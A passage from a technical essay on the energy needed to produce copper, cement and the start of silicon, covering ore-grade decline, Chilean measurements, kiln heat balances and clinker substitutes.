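An abrupt stop is worse, because once the cells freeze, workers have to dig the solid salt and metal out of each one, repair or replace the lining and bring the cells back a few at a time. On March 28 an Iranian attack hit Emirates Global Aluminium's Al Taweelah smelter in Abu Dhabi and forced an emergency shutdown of its 1,262 cells (cell count from MEED, *EGA restarts potline at Al-Taweelah smelter*, 2026). The company restarted the first potline only around the beginning of December and aims for full output in the first quarter of 2027 (Jain, *EGA restarts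 first Al Taweelah potline as smelter restoration reaches 75%*, 2026). Repairing war damage took some of that time.

Smelters need steady power, which adds to the cost of running them on sunlight. At 14 MWh per tonne, a smelter the size of Qatalum draws just over 1,000 MW day and night. Running through 14 hours without sun would take about 14.5 million kWh of storage, or 11.6 million if the smelter ran at 20% below normal power all night. Hydropower, nuclear plants and gas avoid most of this cost, which is one reason smelters cluster around dams and gas fields.

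## Copper and the decline of ore grades

Copper makes up less than 1% of a typical ore, so copper producers use most of their energy to move and grind rock, whereas aluminum smelters use most of theirs to break a chemical bond. Each tonne of rock takes about the same energy to mine and grind whatever its grade, so the energy per tonne of copper rises as the ore grade falls. Researchers disagree about how steeply it rises, and some think the increase will limit how much copper people can mine.

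### Sulfide ore

About four fifths of new copper comes from sulfide minerals such as chalcopyrite, CuFeS₂. Grinding and flotation raise the copper content from about 0.5% to between 20 and 30%. The smelter blows this concentrate into a furnace with oxygen-rich air. Much of the sulfur burns to sulfur dioxide, most of the iron combines with oxygen and sand to form slag, and molten copper-iron sulfide (matte) collects underneath. A converter then blows air through the matte to remove the remaining iron and sulfur. The last reaction leaves copper metal:

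Cu₂S + O₂ → 2 Cu + SO₂

These reactions give off heat. For chalcopyrite the overall change is:

2 CuFeS₂ + 5 O₂ → 2 Cu + 2 FeO + 4 SO₂

Oxidizing copper concentrate releases about 670 kilojoules per mole of copper, or 10.6 GJ per tonne, whereas removing the oxygen from iron ore takes 7.4 GJ per tonne of iron. The concentrate therefore supplies part of the heat for smelting. Smelters still need outside energy because they must make oxygen, drive blowers and turn the sulfur dioxide into sulfuric acid, and because slag and hot gas carry away much of the heat. Koppelaar and Koppelaar (2016), in *The Ore Grade and Depth Influence on Copper Energy Inputs*, quote 9.3 to 12.8 GJ per tonne of copper for modern smelters.

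Copper from the converter is about 99% pure, which is too impure for wire. Refineries cast it into plates and hang them in a bath of copper sulfate and acid. A current dissolves the plates and deposits copper of 99.99% purity on the opposite electrodes. Since copper dissolves on one side and forms on the other, the reaction itself needs almost no voltage, and about 0.3 volts is enough to drive the current. Depositing a tonne takes 843 kAh of charge, so the cells use about 0.27 MWh, or 1 GJ.

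### Oxide ore

Near the surface, air and water have turned some sulfides into oxides, which flotation recovers poorly. Miners crush this ore, pile it into heaps and sprinkle it with dilute sulfuric acid:

CuO + H₂SO₄ → CuSO₄ + H₂O

An organic liquid then extracts the copper from the solution and leaves the iron behind. Stronger acid strips the copper out of the organic liquid, and electrolysis deposits it as pure metal. This last step, electrowinning, needs about 2 volts because the anode does not dissolve and the cell must release oxygen from water instead. The cells use roughly seven times as much electricity as those in a refinery.

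Koppelaar and Koppelaar reproduce figures that Marsden published in 2008 for eight mines of the US company Freeport-McMoRan. These figures must count electricity as delivered, since the electrowinning figure would otherwise be impossibly low.

| Step (GJ per tonne of copper) | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both routes:** mining | 6.3 | 13.7 | 27.4 |
| **Both routes:** crushing | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
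| **Sulfide:** grinding | 6.4–10.6 | 11.9–21.1 | 23.9–42.2 |
| **Sulfide:** flotation, regrinding and waste disposal | 2.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| **Sulfide:** smelting and converting | 11.3 | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| **Sulfide:** electrorefining | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| **Oxide:** heap leaching | 1.1 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| **Oxide:** solvent extraction | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| **Oxide:** electrowinning | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Total for sulfide ore | 33–37 | 49–58 | 80–99 |
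| Total for oxide ore | 21 | 31 | 48 |

The refining figure is far above the 1 GJ that the cells need, so it probably covers the whole refinery. Shipping concentrate to a distant smelter adds about 7 GJ, since at least 70% of the concentrate isn't copper.

Oxide ore appears to need less energy partly because the table omits the energy used to make the acid. Norgate and Jahanshahi included the energy used to make chemicals and other supplies. For ore containing 0.5% copper, they estimated the embodied energy at 179 GJ per tonne for leached copper and 131 GJ for smelted copper. Heap leaching also recovers less of the copper in the ore than flotation does.

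### The rock behind a tonne of copper

A tonne of 0.5% ore contains 5 kg of copper, and a flotation plant that recovers 87% of it produces 4.35 kg. One tonne of copper therefore requires about 230 tonnes of ore. Open-pit mines also have to remove waste rock to reach the ore. The next table is based on an assumed 2 tonnes of waste rock per tonne of ore, although the ratio varies widely between mines.

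Grinding takes 10 kWh per tonne of ore in the earlier example of Bond's law. At an ore grade of 0.5%, that is 2.3 MWh (8.3 GJ) per tonne of copper. Real plants use more. Cochilco's *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025), the yearly energy survey by Chile's state copper commission, covers 49 operations with 98% of the country's output. Chilean concentrators, which grind and float the ore, averaged 78 MJ (22 kWh) of electricity per tonne of ore from 2010 to 2024. In 2024 the open pits used another 71 MJ of fuel per tonne of ore, including the fuel for moving waste rock.

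| Per tonne of copper | 1% ore | 0.5% ore | 0.25% ore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ore (tonnes) | 115 | 230 | 460 |
| Waste rock (tonnes) | 230 | 460 | 920 |
| Grinding at 10 kWh per tonne of ore (MWh) | 1.15 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Whole concentrator at the Chilean rate (GJ) | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| Pit fuel at the Chilean rate (GJ) | 8 | 16 | 33 |

Poorer ore usually also loses a larger share of its copper in the flotation plant, so the last column is a little too low.

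### Falling grades, and what Chile measured

In 1900, miners worked ore containing about 3% copper. *Re-evaluating Copper Supply* (Philibert and Arndt, 2025), a study for the French institute Ifri, gives world average grades of 1.7% in 1930, 1.3% in 1970, 0.7% in 2010 and 0.58% now.

Flotation, larger trucks and higher prices made it profitable to mine rock that earlier companies had left alone, so the decline in ore grades does not by itself show that rich ore has run out. Known reserves, the ore that companies could mine at current prices, grew from 325 million tonnes of copper in 1995 to about 1 billion in 2023, while yearly mine output rose from 10.5 to 23 million tonnes.

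Chile, which mines about a quarter of the world's copper, has the best measured record of energy use. From 2010 to 2024 its average ore grade fell from 0.75% to 0.62% while output hardly changed, and the energy used per tonne of copper rose 51.5%, from 23.9 to 36.2 GJ. These figures count electricity as delivered. They exclude the smelting of exported concentrate, so copper metal made from Chilean ore takes more energy than this.

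If energy use had risen only in proportion to ore tonnage, the drop in average grade would have added about 21%. Cochilco's totals by process show where the rest of the increase came from. Fuel for open pits added 6.5 GJ per tonne of copper, and electricity for concentrators added 4.8 GJ. Seawater, which the mines use because the northern desert has little fresh water, added about 2 GJ. Leaching declined as oxide deposits ran out, which reduced fuel and electricity use by about 1.8 GJ.

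As the simple calculation predicts, the concentrators' electricity use rose much more per tonne of copper (46%) than per tonne of ore (4.8%). This implies that they needed about 40% more ore for each tonne of copper. Their ore grade must have fallen faster than the national average, which also includes leached ore.

The pits did worse because fuel use per tonne of ore also rose by 46%, which Cochilco attributes to older, deeper pits with longer hauls. Location also affects energy use. Desalting seawater and pumping it to the mines took about 13 kWh per cubic meter, four fifths of it for pumping. At Los Pelambres, high in the Andes, a conveyor that carries ore downhill generated 9% of the mine's electricity in 2024.

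### Three curves

Magdalena, Torrubia and Valero (2025), in *Assessing the role of renewable energy in mitigating the impacts*, assume that the energy for mining and concentrating copper follows a power law:

E = E₀ · (G₀ / G)^0.529

E₀ is the present energy per tonne of copper, G₀ the present grade and G the future grade. Halving the grade multiplies the energy by 2^0.529, or 1.44. The exponent comes from earlier work, including Calvo and colleagues' *Decreasing Ore Grades in Global Metallic Mining* (2016), which drew on mining companies' annual and sustainability reports.

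With an exponent near one half, halving the grade doubles the ore needed per tonne of copper but raises energy use by only 44%, so each tonne of ore takes 28% less energy. A lower grade does not itself make rock easier to grind. The likely explanation is that companies open low-grade mines only where the deposit is large, shallow or soft, or has little waste rock on top. The exponent describes differences between existing mines, and it probably understates how much energy use rises when a given mine moves to poorer ore.

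Koppelaar and Koppelaar found a much steeper rise. They gathered 191 yearly records from 28 mining operations in nine countries for 2003 to 2015. From each total they subtracted standard amounts for smelting and refining, and for by-products such as gold and molybdenum. For surface mines with flotation plants, their best fit was:

E = exp(1.463 + 0.000374 · D + 0.0119 / G)

E is in GJ per tonne of copper, D is the depth in meters and G is the grade as a fraction. At a depth of 300 m, the formula gives 52 GJ at 0.5%, 95 GJ at 0.4% and 255 GJ at 0.3%. They found no effect of grade on energy use at mines that only leach their ore.

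The next table compares both laws with a third estimate, which multiplies the tonnage of ore by the Chilean rates above. The power law takes its starting value from that estimate at a grade of 0.5%. All three columns cover only mining and concentrating.

| Ore grade | In proportion to ore (GJ per tonne of copper) | Power law | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17 | 24 | 16 |
| 0.5% | 34 | 34 | 52 |
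| 0.4% | 43 | 39 | 95 |
| 0.3% | 57 | 45 | 255 |
| 0.25% | 69 | 50 | 564 |

The exponential curve fits well at the grades where most mines operate. It gives 24 GJ at Chile's 2010 grade and 33 GJ at its 2024 grade, close to the measured 23.9 and 36.2 GJ, while the power law predicts a rise of only 11%. Some of that agreement is coincidence, because the Chilean totals also include leaching, seawater and some smelting.

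Few data support the curve below an ore grade of 0.5%. The lowest-grade mines that Koppelaar and Koppelaar name, El Salvador, Bingham Canyon and Palabora, had ore of about 0.5% and used 47, 81 and 93 GJ per tonne. Two of them were very deep, at 900 and 1,200 m. All three companies ran their own smelters, so the mining figures include any smelting energy above the standard deduction. The fit for surface mines uses 37 records, many from the same mine in different years.

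The shape of the curve came from a statistical choice. A linear equation, with energy proportional to 1/G, left errors that were not normally distributed, so Koppelaar and Koppelaar took the logarithm of the energy. This makes energy grow exponentially with the tonnage of ore per tonne of copper. For the curve to hold as the grade falls from 0.5% to 0.3%, the energy per tonne of *ore* would have to triple, from about 230 to 670 MJ. Deeper pits and harder rock can raise it, as they did in Chile, but a lower grade alone would not triple it.

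Finer mineral grains are a more plausible danger. In Norgate and Jahanshahi's model, copper from 0.5% ore has an embodied energy of 131 GJ per tonne if the plant grinds to 75 µm and 244 GJ per tonne if it has to grind to 5 µm. At either grind size, energy rises linearly with the tonnage of ore.

### Barrier or steady progress

Koppelaar and Koppelaar interpret the steep rise in energy use below a grade of 0.5% as a "biophysical barrier" under present technology. Aitik, a large open-pit mine in northern Sweden, already operates well below that grade. Boliden's *Mineral Resources and Mineral Reserves Aitik* lists 1,051 million tonnes of ore at an average of 0.24% copper at the end of 2025. The fitted curve gives nearly 700 GJ per tonne of copper at that grade.

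Aitik mills roughly 40 million tonnes of ore a year to produce about 84,000 tonnes of copper. At 700 GJ per tonne of copper, it would use 58 million GJ a year, more than a quarter of what Chile's copper industry used in 2024 to produce 66 times as much. The curve therefore can't hold for every mine at such grades. Aitik is unusually efficient, and its gold and silver help pay for the work, so it shows that low-grade mining is possible but not that most poor deposits would be as cheap to mine.

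Philibert and Arndt argue that technology has offset the fall in ore grades and will probably continue to do so. Producing a tonne of copper took about 70 GJ in 1930, 53 GJ in 1970 and 69 GJ in 2010, although the ore grade fell from 1.7% to 0.7%. These are primary energy figures from a process model of the industry, and they include the energy used to make supplies such as acid and grinding balls.

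Two of the gains behind this record can't continue for long. Part of the drop before 1970 came from power stations that burned less fuel per kWh, which doesn't help a mine that runs on solar power. After 1970, flash smelting, which uses the heat of the burning concentrate, cut the model's energy for smelting and refining from 28 to 16 GJ per tonne. Meanwhile, the energy for mining and concentrating roughly doubled. Eliminating the remaining smelting and refining energy would offset only a modest further fall in grade.

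Chile's measurements since 2010 are also evidence against the claim that technology keeps pace with falling ore grades, as energy use rose by half. Cleaner electricity has helped limit emissions, with renewable sources supplying 78% of the power for Chilean copper mining in 2024. CRU analysts Wan and Butterworth expect the industry's emissions per tonne of copper to stay roughly level until mid-century, as falling grades offset the gains from cleaner power.

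Philibert and Arndt also list technologies that could lower energy use. Electric trucks avoid the heat losses of diesel engines and could save much of the pit fuel in the calculation above. Pulsed power, which breaks rock from the inside with electric arcs, might cut the electricity used for crushing and grinding by up to 80%, but no large mine depends on it.

If demand grows slowly, the choice of curve makes little difference over the next few decades. Philibert and Arndt expect the average grade to fall only to 0.53% by 2050. That would increase the energy used in mining and concentrating by 5% under the power law, 9% if energy is proportional to ore tonnage, and 21% under the exponential fit.

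### Much larger demand

Most forecasts show copper demand doubling by 2050, but an automated economy could use up deposits much faster. If mine output started at 23 million tonnes a year and doubled every two years, miners would use up today's reserves of 1 billion tonnes in 8 years. The US Geological Survey estimates that all resources, discovered and undiscovered, total about 5 billion tonnes, mostly within a kilometer of the surface. At the same growth rate, they would last 12 or 13 years. Kesler and Wilkinson, quoted by Philibert and Arndt, estimate that 89 billion tonnes lie within 3.3 km of the surface. Geologists would first have to find that copper, and it would last about 21 years.

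Such an economy would soon have to mine poorer or deeper ore. At Aitik, for example, the measured and indicated rock beyond the reserves averages 0.17% copper. Based on the Freeport-McMoRan figures, a tonne of copper from 0.25% ore would take 80 to 99 GJ of final energy, about the same as a tonne of new aluminum. Mining 23 million tonnes of copper a year at that grade would take about 2 billion GJ, a twentieth of what the steel industry uses. That energy demand would be manageable, but the mines would have to dig and grind more than twice as much rock as they do now, and the extra trucks and mills would need more steel and copper.

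Mining at greater depth adds less to energy use than might be expected. Lifting 230 tonnes of ore by a kilometer takes 2.3 GJ of work, though pumping and cooling add to that. Koppelaar and Koppelaar found that electricity use rose by about 7% per 100 m of depth. Ordinary rock poses a harder limit because its copper atoms sit inside the crystals of other minerals, and flotation can't separate them.

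### Scrap

Koppelaar and Koppelaar cite two estimates for recycled copper, 6.3 and 18 GJ per tonne, neither of which includes transport. Clean wire needs little more than melting, while mixed scrap has to go back through a converter and a refinery. Electrorefining removes nearly all impurities, so recycled copper can be as pure as new metal, unlike most recycled aluminum.

Philibert and Arndt say that a third of the 27 million tonnes of copper used in 2023 came from recycling. Mines produced 23 million tonnes that year, so recycling could have supplied only about 15% of the 27 million. The one-third share is correct only if the total also includes scrap that factories melt down directly without refining. Fast growth in copper use would shrink the share that comes from old products, as it does for steel and aluminum.

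### Aluminum in place of copper

Aluminum has 61% of copper's conductivity and 30% of its density. An aluminum wire therefore needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper wire with the same resistance, but 0.49 tonnes of aluminum can replace a tonne of copper. Making 0.49 tonnes of new aluminum takes about 43 GJ of final energy. Making a tonne of copper takes 44 to 52 GJ at today's average ore grade, based on the Freeport-McMoRan figures, and at a grade of 0.25% it takes about twice as much energy as making the aluminum. Bauxite is also far richer than copper ore, and its grade has not declined in the same way.

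Power companies already use aluminum for overhead lines and thick cables, where the extra width hardly matters. Optical fiber and plastic pipes replace copper in other uses. Copper is harder to replace in motors, because the windings have to fit into slots in a steel core. Aluminum windings take up more room for the same resistance, so the core has to be larger, and making the extra steel uses some of the energy saved on wire.

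## Cement and the heat of the clinker kiln

Cement needs far less energy per tonne than steel, aluminum or copper, but the world makes twice as much of it as steel. Kilns heat ground limestone (mostly calcium carbonate, CaCO₃) and clay until they fuse into hard gray nodules called clinker. Mills then grind the clinker with a little gypsum, and usually some cheaper powder, to make cement. Builders mix cement with water, sand and gravel to make concrete. The water reacts with the cement to form a solid that binds the sand and gravel.

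The table gives typical final energy for each material.

| Material | GJ per tonne | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Crushed limestone | 0.03 | Blasting, hauling and crushing |
| Clinker | 3.8 | 3.5 GJ of fuel and 70 kWh of electricity |
| Cement with 71% clinker | 2.9 | 2.5 GJ of fuel and 100 kWh of electricity |
| Concrete with 12% cement | 0.4 | Cement, sand, gravel and mixing |

Making steel from ore takes about 50 times as much energy per tonne as making concrete, but the world makes enough cement for roughly 30 billion tonnes of concrete a year, or nearly four tonnes per person. Hasanbeigi and Wang estimate in *Coal in Cement and Concrete* that the cement industry used 10.1 billion GJ of fuel in 2024. Electricity adds about 1.4 billion GJ, and the total is more than the energy used to make new aluminum and copper combined. They calculated the fuel use from clinker output and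 typical kiln performance because national energy balances don't report cement separately.

### Along the kiln line

The European Cement Research Academy's *Evaluation of the energy performance of cement kilns* (2017) describes the usual modern plant. A raw mill grinds limestone and clay into a powder called raw meal, while hot exhaust gas from the kiln dries it. The meal then drops through the preheater, a tower of three to six cyclone stages. In each stage, the meal mixes with hot gas rising from below, and the cyclone separates it from the gas and passes it down to the next stage. The meal reaches about 750 °C by the bottom of the tower.

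The meal then enters the precalciner, a chamber that burns up to 60% of the plant's fuel. The precalciner holds the meal at 850 to 900 °C and drives off most of the carbon dioxide. The rest of the fuel burns in the rotary kiln, a sloping steel tube lined with heat-resistant brick. As the tube turns, the meal moves toward a flame of up to 2,000 °C, and after 20 to 30 minutes it leaves as clinker at about 1,450 °C. In the cooler, fans blow air through the clinker, and much of this heated air feeds the flames in the kiln and precalciner.

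Three reactions do most of the chemical work:

CaCO₃ → CaO + CO₂

2 CaO + SiO₂ → Ca₂SiO₄

Ca₂SiO₄ + CaO → Ca₃SiO₅

The first reaction, calcination, absorbs 178 kilojoules per mole. The second combines the resulting lime with silica from clay and sand to make belite, and releases 126 kilojoules. The third turns belite into alite, which makes up about two thirds of clinker and gives concrete most of its early strength. This reaction absorbs only 13 kilojoules, but it determines how hot the kiln must be, because alite forms at a useful speed only above about 1,300 °C, when aluminum and iron compounds in the meal melt and let calcium move between grains.

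### The minimum for clinker

A tonne of typical clinker contains about 650 kg of lime, or 11,590 moles, which takes 1.16 tonnes of calcium carbonate. If the clinker has 65% alite and 13% belite, the heat needed is:

| Reaction | GJ per tonne of clinker |
|---|---|
| Driving carbon dioxide out of the carbonate | 2.07 |
| Driving water out of the clay minerals | 0.07 |
| Forming the calcium silicates | −0.42 |
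| Total | 1.72 |

The chemical reactions that form clinker theoretically need 1.65 to 1.80 GJ of heat per tonne, according to ECRA's *Development of State of the Art Techniques in Cement Manufacturing* (2017). *Assessing minimum energy requirements and emissions for different raw material compositions* (Bolson, Sarfraz and Drewniok, 2025) calculates 1.60 to 1.76 GJ across 3,738 mixtures of raw materials, so the choice of stone and clay makes little difference to the heat required.

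Moisture matters more. Drying raw materials with 3 to 15% water takes another 0.2 to 1.0 GJ per tonne of clinker, according to ECRA.

Bolson and colleagues also give a "practical minimum" of 2.95 to 3.11 GJ, which includes the energy for heating the raw meal. The best Indian plant already uses only 2.82 GJ, so this isn't a hard floor. Heating the meal to its peak temperature takes about 2.1 GJ, but the preheater and cooler recover most of that. Their own model gives a practical minimum of 1.85 to 2.5 GJ with various improvements.

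### Where the rest of the heat goes

The balance below is for a coal-fired kiln with five cyclone stages that uses 3.1 GJ per tonne of clinker. The values for the reactions, walls, exhaust gas and drying are from ECRA, and the last entry is the remainder.

| Heat per tonne of clinker | GJ |
|---|---|
| Chemical reactions | 1.75 |
| Exhaust gas: drying raw materials with 6% moisture | 0.41 |
| Exhaust gas: not used for drying | 0.25 |
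| Losses through the walls | 0.32 |
| Surplus hot air from the cooler, and heat left in the clinker | 0.37 |
| Total | 3.10 |

The reactions take 56% of the heat. In Darmanto's heat balance of a cement plant they took 52%.

Adding a cyclone stage cools the exhaust gas further and saves roughly 0.1 GJ. But cooler gas can remove less moisture, so plants with wet raw materials build fewer stages. ECRA's modeled kilns have six stages for 3% moisture and three for 12%. A plant with three stages may therefore use heat efficiently even though its energy intensity is high.

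Insulating the kiln has not worked. When operators tried it, the steel shell cooled, and salts condensed on it and damaged the brick lining and its anchors. Operators also need a bare shell to measure its temperature and find hot spots.

About a third of cement plants run turbines on waste heat, according to *New data insights* (Han, 2026), which summarizes Global Energy Monitor's database of 3,884 plants. These turbines typically generate around 30 kWh per tonne of clinker.

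### Average kilns and the best ones

The Global Cement and Concrete Association (GCCA), which represents producers, runs the main database on kiln performance. The table compares the database's average with ECRA's ranges for state-of-the-art kilns and with Indian results from *The future generation of cement kiln technology* (Harder, 2025).

| Kilns | Fuel (GJ per tonne of clinker) |
|---|---|
| Wet process | up to 5.7 |
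| Dry, three cyclone stages | 3.4–3.8 |
| Dry, four stages | 3.2–3.6 |
| Dry, five stages | 3.1–3.5 |
| Dry, six stages | 3.0–3.4 |
| Average in the GCCA database, 2014 | 3.5 |
| Average measured in India | 3.04 |
| Best Indian plant | 2.82 |

Wet kilns take in a slurry that is more than a third water. Boiling off nearly a tonne of water per tonne of clinker takes about 2.1 GJ, more than the clinker-forming reactions need.

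Kiln efficiency seems to have stopped improving about ten years ago. According to WBCSD's *Publication of the CSI GNR 2014 data*, average heat use fell from 4.26 GJ per tonne of clinker in 1990 to 3.50 GJ in 2014. GCCA's *GNR 2.0*, with data for 2024, reports a 17% improvement in energy efficiency since 1990. If that figure refers to kiln fuel, the 2024 average was about 3.53 GJ. Producers now burn more waste and biomass, which are often wet and carry more heat out with the exhaust, but this probably adds only a few hundredths of a gigajoule. In 2017, ECRA expected the average to reach 3.3 to 3.4 GJ by 2030.

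The database also represents China poorly, though China made about 45% of the world's cement in 2025. In 2014 the database covered only 21% of world output. Chinese regulators use a benchmark of 100 kg of standard coal (2.9 GJ) per tonne of clinker for efficient plants and a limit of 117 kg (3.4 GJ) for existing ones. Both figures include electricity as delivered. The government's plan for 2025 aimed to cut energy use per tonne of clinker by 3.7% from 2020, according to Climate Cooperation China.

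If every kiln used 2.9 GJ per tonne of clinker instead of 3.5, the industry would save about 1.6 billion GJ a year, or 14% of its energy. At the normal pace of replacement, that would take decades, because kilns usually last 40 years or more, according to Han, and Chinese plants are on average 18 years old. The best kilns have little room to improve. In India, the best result for six-stage kilns improved by only 1.6% between 2014 and 2023.

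Electricity offers larger relative savings. Hasanbeigi and Wang put typical use at 100 kWh per tonne of cement, about 40% of it for the final grinding of clinker, while the best Indian plant uses 56 kWh. The main way to reduce electricity use is to replace ball mills with roller presses or vertical roller mills. The 100 kWh is 0.36 GJ of final energy, an eighth of the total for cement. If electricity is counted as the fuel burned to generate it, the figure rises to about 1 GJ, more than a quarter of the total.

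### Carbon dioxide from the stone

Calcium carbonate is 44% carbon dioxide by weight, so the limestone for a tonne of clinker gives off about 510 kg of the gas. Burning 3.5 GJ of coal gives off another 330 kg. The total of 840 kg is close to the 842 kg that ECRA uses for its reference plant, and 61% of it comes from the limestone. The European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental groups, puts the share at almost 60% (EEB (2026)).

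A more efficient kiln burns less fuel but releases the same amount of CO2 from the limestone, so the limestone's share of emissions rises. At 2.8 GJ per tonne of clinker, that share is about two thirds. Electric heating would also not reduce the 510 kg of CO2 that the limestone releases per tonne of clinker.

The usual method of capturing a kiln's carbon dioxide absorbs it in a liquid and then heats the liquid to release it, which takes roughly 3 to 3.5 GJ of heat per tonne of carbon dioxide. Capturing 90% of the emissions this way would add about 2.5 GJ per tonne of clinker, or 70% of the fuel the kiln burns now, minus any waste heat the plant could use.

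According to GCCA's *Cement & Concrete Industry Net Zero Action & Progress Report 2025/26* (2025), the first commercial-scale "net-zero" cement plant became fully operational in 2025. Han notes, however, that existing capture projects remove only a fraction of a plant's emissions.

### Cement with less clinker

Making clinker uses almost all the fuel in cement production, so the cheapest way to save energy is to blend it with other materials. Cement averages 71% clinker worldwide and 88% in the United States, according to IRENA. Companies in the GCCA database cut their share from 83% in 1990 to 74.5% in 2014. GCCA reports a 10.9% improvement between 1990 and 2024, which implies a share of about 74%, so the share has barely changed since 2014.

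Han found that only 14.3% of cement plants replace more than 5% of their clinker. That figure can't describe the whole industry, because clinker's average share of cement worldwide would then be far above the actual 71%. The database probably counts only plants that publish their replacement rates.

Blast furnace slag is among the best substitutes for clinker. If the steelworks cools it quickly with water, it turns to a glass that hardens much as cement does, and the cement maker only has to dry and grind it. But furnaces yield roughly 300 kg of slag per tonne of iron, or about 0.4 billion tonnes a year. That is a tenth of cement output, and the industry already uses much of it. The other common substitute is fly ash from coal power stations. An economy that ran on solar power and made its iron with hydrogen would produce neither blast furnace slag nor fly ash.

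Ground limestone can be added to cement without being fired in a kiln. Hatfield reports that blended cement made up 63% of US cement shipments in the first nine months of 2025, and that an estimated 95% of that blended cement was mixed with limestone. US standards allow limestone-blended cement to contain up to 15% limestone.

Clay is abundant enough to replace more. Heating kaolin-rich clay to 700–850 °C drives out water instead of carbon dioxide and leaves a powder that reacts with the lime that hardening cement releases. The reaction needs about 0.6 GJ per tonne of product, and working plants use 2 to 3 GJ because they also dry and heat the clay. A common recipe has 50% clinker, 30% calcined clay, 15% limestone and 5% gypsum. At 2.5 GJ per tonne of calcined clay, its fuel use is:

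0.50 × 3.5 + 0.30 × 2.5 = 2.5 GJ per tonne of cement

Cement made with calcined clay takes 2.5 GJ per tonne, a quarter less than the 3.3 GJ for cement with 95% clinker. But today's average cement also takes 2.5 GJ, because it contains slag and ash, which need no kiln fuel. Calcined clay would therefore mainly keep the average from rising as slag and ash become scarce. Only 1.2% of plants calcine clay, according to Han.

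Producers can also reduce the heat needed by making clinker richer in belite. Making belite from limestone and silica takes 1.34 GJ per tonne, compared with 1.85 GJ for alite. Cement made from this clinker hardens slowly, though, which would delay construction.

### Cement without a limestone kiln

Two US companies are trying to avoid the kiln's chemistry. One of them, Sublime Systems, splits water in an electrolyzer, making acid at one electrode and alkali at the other. The acid dissolves calcium from carbon-free minerals, and the alkali turns it into calcium hydroxide, which hardens when mixed with reactive silica and water.

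The charge this takes follows from Faraday's law, as in an aluminum cell. Each calcium ion needs two electrons, so producing as much lime as a tonne of clinker contains takes:

11,590 × 2 × 96,485 = 2.24 × 10⁹ coulombs = 621 kAh

At an assumed 2.5 volts, that takes 1.55 MWh, or 5.6 GJ, about 50% more energy than a kiln's fuel. The cell also makes about 23 kg of hydrogen, which contains 2.8 GJ of fuel energy, and a cement based on calcium hydroxide may need less lime than clinker does. The process could therefore use anywhere from somewhat less final energy than a kiln to much more, but it has a clear advantage in lower emissions.

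Brimstone starts from rock that contains calcium silicate and no carbonate. In theory, making alite from pure wollastonite (CaSiO₃) takes about 0.7 GJ per tonne, little more than a third of the energy needed with limestone. But common silicate rocks such as basalt contain only about 10% lime, so a tonne of clinker would take at least 6.5 tonnes of rock. The process also needs heat to recover the acid that dissolves the rock. Brimstone plans to sell alumina and clinker substitutes from the same rock, which would spread the energy over more products.

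Harder lists two planned plants: a Sublime plant that would make 30,000 tonnes a year, due in 2026, and a Brimstone plant in Nevada that would make 140,000 tonnes a year, due by 2030. The US Department of Energy cancelled grants to both companies in May 2025. At full output, the two plants together would make less than 0.01% of the world's cement. There are no energy data yet from a commercial-size plant for either process, so the figures above are based on chemistry alone.

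### How much cement machines would need

Much of today's cement goes into homes, roads and public works. An automated economy would need less of these per unit of output, but its factories would still need floors and foundations. Each square meter of a concrete floor 20 cm thick weighs 480 kg, contains about 58 kg of cement and takes 0.19 GJ to make. Footings for columns and heavy machines might double that.

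Building 1,000 square kilometers of new factories a year, roughly the floor space of all US manufacturing, would take 120 million tonnes of cement at 120 kg per square meter. That is 3% of world output. If construction doubled every two years, after about ten years it would use as much cement as the whole world does now.

Existing kilns could supply the early growth. Hatfield puts world clinker capacity at 3.8 billion tonnes a year and Han at 3.5 billion, while output is about 2.7 billion. The idle kilns could make clinker for another 1.2 to 1.5 billion tonnes of cement. Many of them are in China, where cement output fell by nearly 293 million tonnes between 2022 and 2024, according to Harder.

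Limestone is so common that cement producers would not face declining ore grades as copper miners do. But recycling would not help them, because crushed concrete is used as gravel, not cement.

GCCA, which represents cement makers, states that no material can replace concrete at the scale the world needs, and the energy figures support this where loads are heavy. A cubic meter of ordinary concrete takes about 1 GJ to make and can bear about 30 newtons per square millimeter. Structural steel can bear about 350 but takes 170 GJ per cubic meter, so a steel column needs about 15 times as much energy as a plain concrete one for the same load. Reinforcing the concrete with 100 kg of steel per cubic meter adds 2.2 GJ if the steel is made from ore, but the steel column still needs nearly five times as much energy.

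More materials can support lighter loads. Many solar farms already stand on steel posts driven into the soil, and compacted gravel can carry vehicles and some machinery. Wood and cut stone take little energy to produce, but trees grow far more slowly than an economy that doubles every few years.

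## Silicon from quartz to solar and electronic grade

Polysilicon takes more energy per tonne to produce than steel, aluminum, copper or cement. Making it from quartz takes about 300 GJ of final energy per tonne, compared with 87 GJ for new aluminum. Roughly a quarter of the 300 GJ goes into the furnace that removes the oxygen from quartz, and the rest goes into purification. Silicon producers usually quote electricity use in kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and 1 kWh/kg equals 3.6 GJ per tonne.

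Producers sort silicon into grades by purity. The number of dopant atoms, such as phosphorus and boron, matters most in a solar cell or chip because a few per billion change how silicon conducts.

| Grade | Purity | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
| Metallurgical | 98 to 99.5% silicon | Aluminum alloys, silicones, raw material for the purer grades |
| Solar | At most about 6 dopant atoms per billion | Solar cells |
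| Electronic | At most 0.04 to 0.4 dopant atoms per billion | Chips |

The limits for the two purer grades come from a table in *Analysis of the Electricity Consumption for the Production of Electronic-Grade Polysilicon* (Brailovsky, Gervais and Nold, 2025), a study by Germany's Fraunhofer Institute for Solar Energy Systems for the polysilicon maker Wacker. Sellers sometimes advertise "12N" (twelve nines) silicon. Bernreuter Research's *A silicon purity of 12N only exists in the world of marketers* dismisses the claim, and the Chinese standard supports that view, since even its strictest electronic grade allows about 20 carbon atoms per billion.

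### The arc furnace

Quartz is silicon dioxide, and splitting it into silicon and oxygen absorbs 911 kilojoules per mole. A kilogram of silicon contains 35.6 moles, so the minimum is 32.4 megajoules, or 9.0 kWh per kilogram. Industry uses carbon to take the oxygen away, at about 2,000 °C:

SiO₂ + 2 C → Si + 2 CO

Reducing quartz with carbon absorbs only 695 kilojoules per mole of silicon because forming carbon monoxide releases energy, according to the University of Wuppertal's *The First Step toward Silicones*. Electricity has to supply this heat, which comes to 6.9 kWh per kilogram of silicon.

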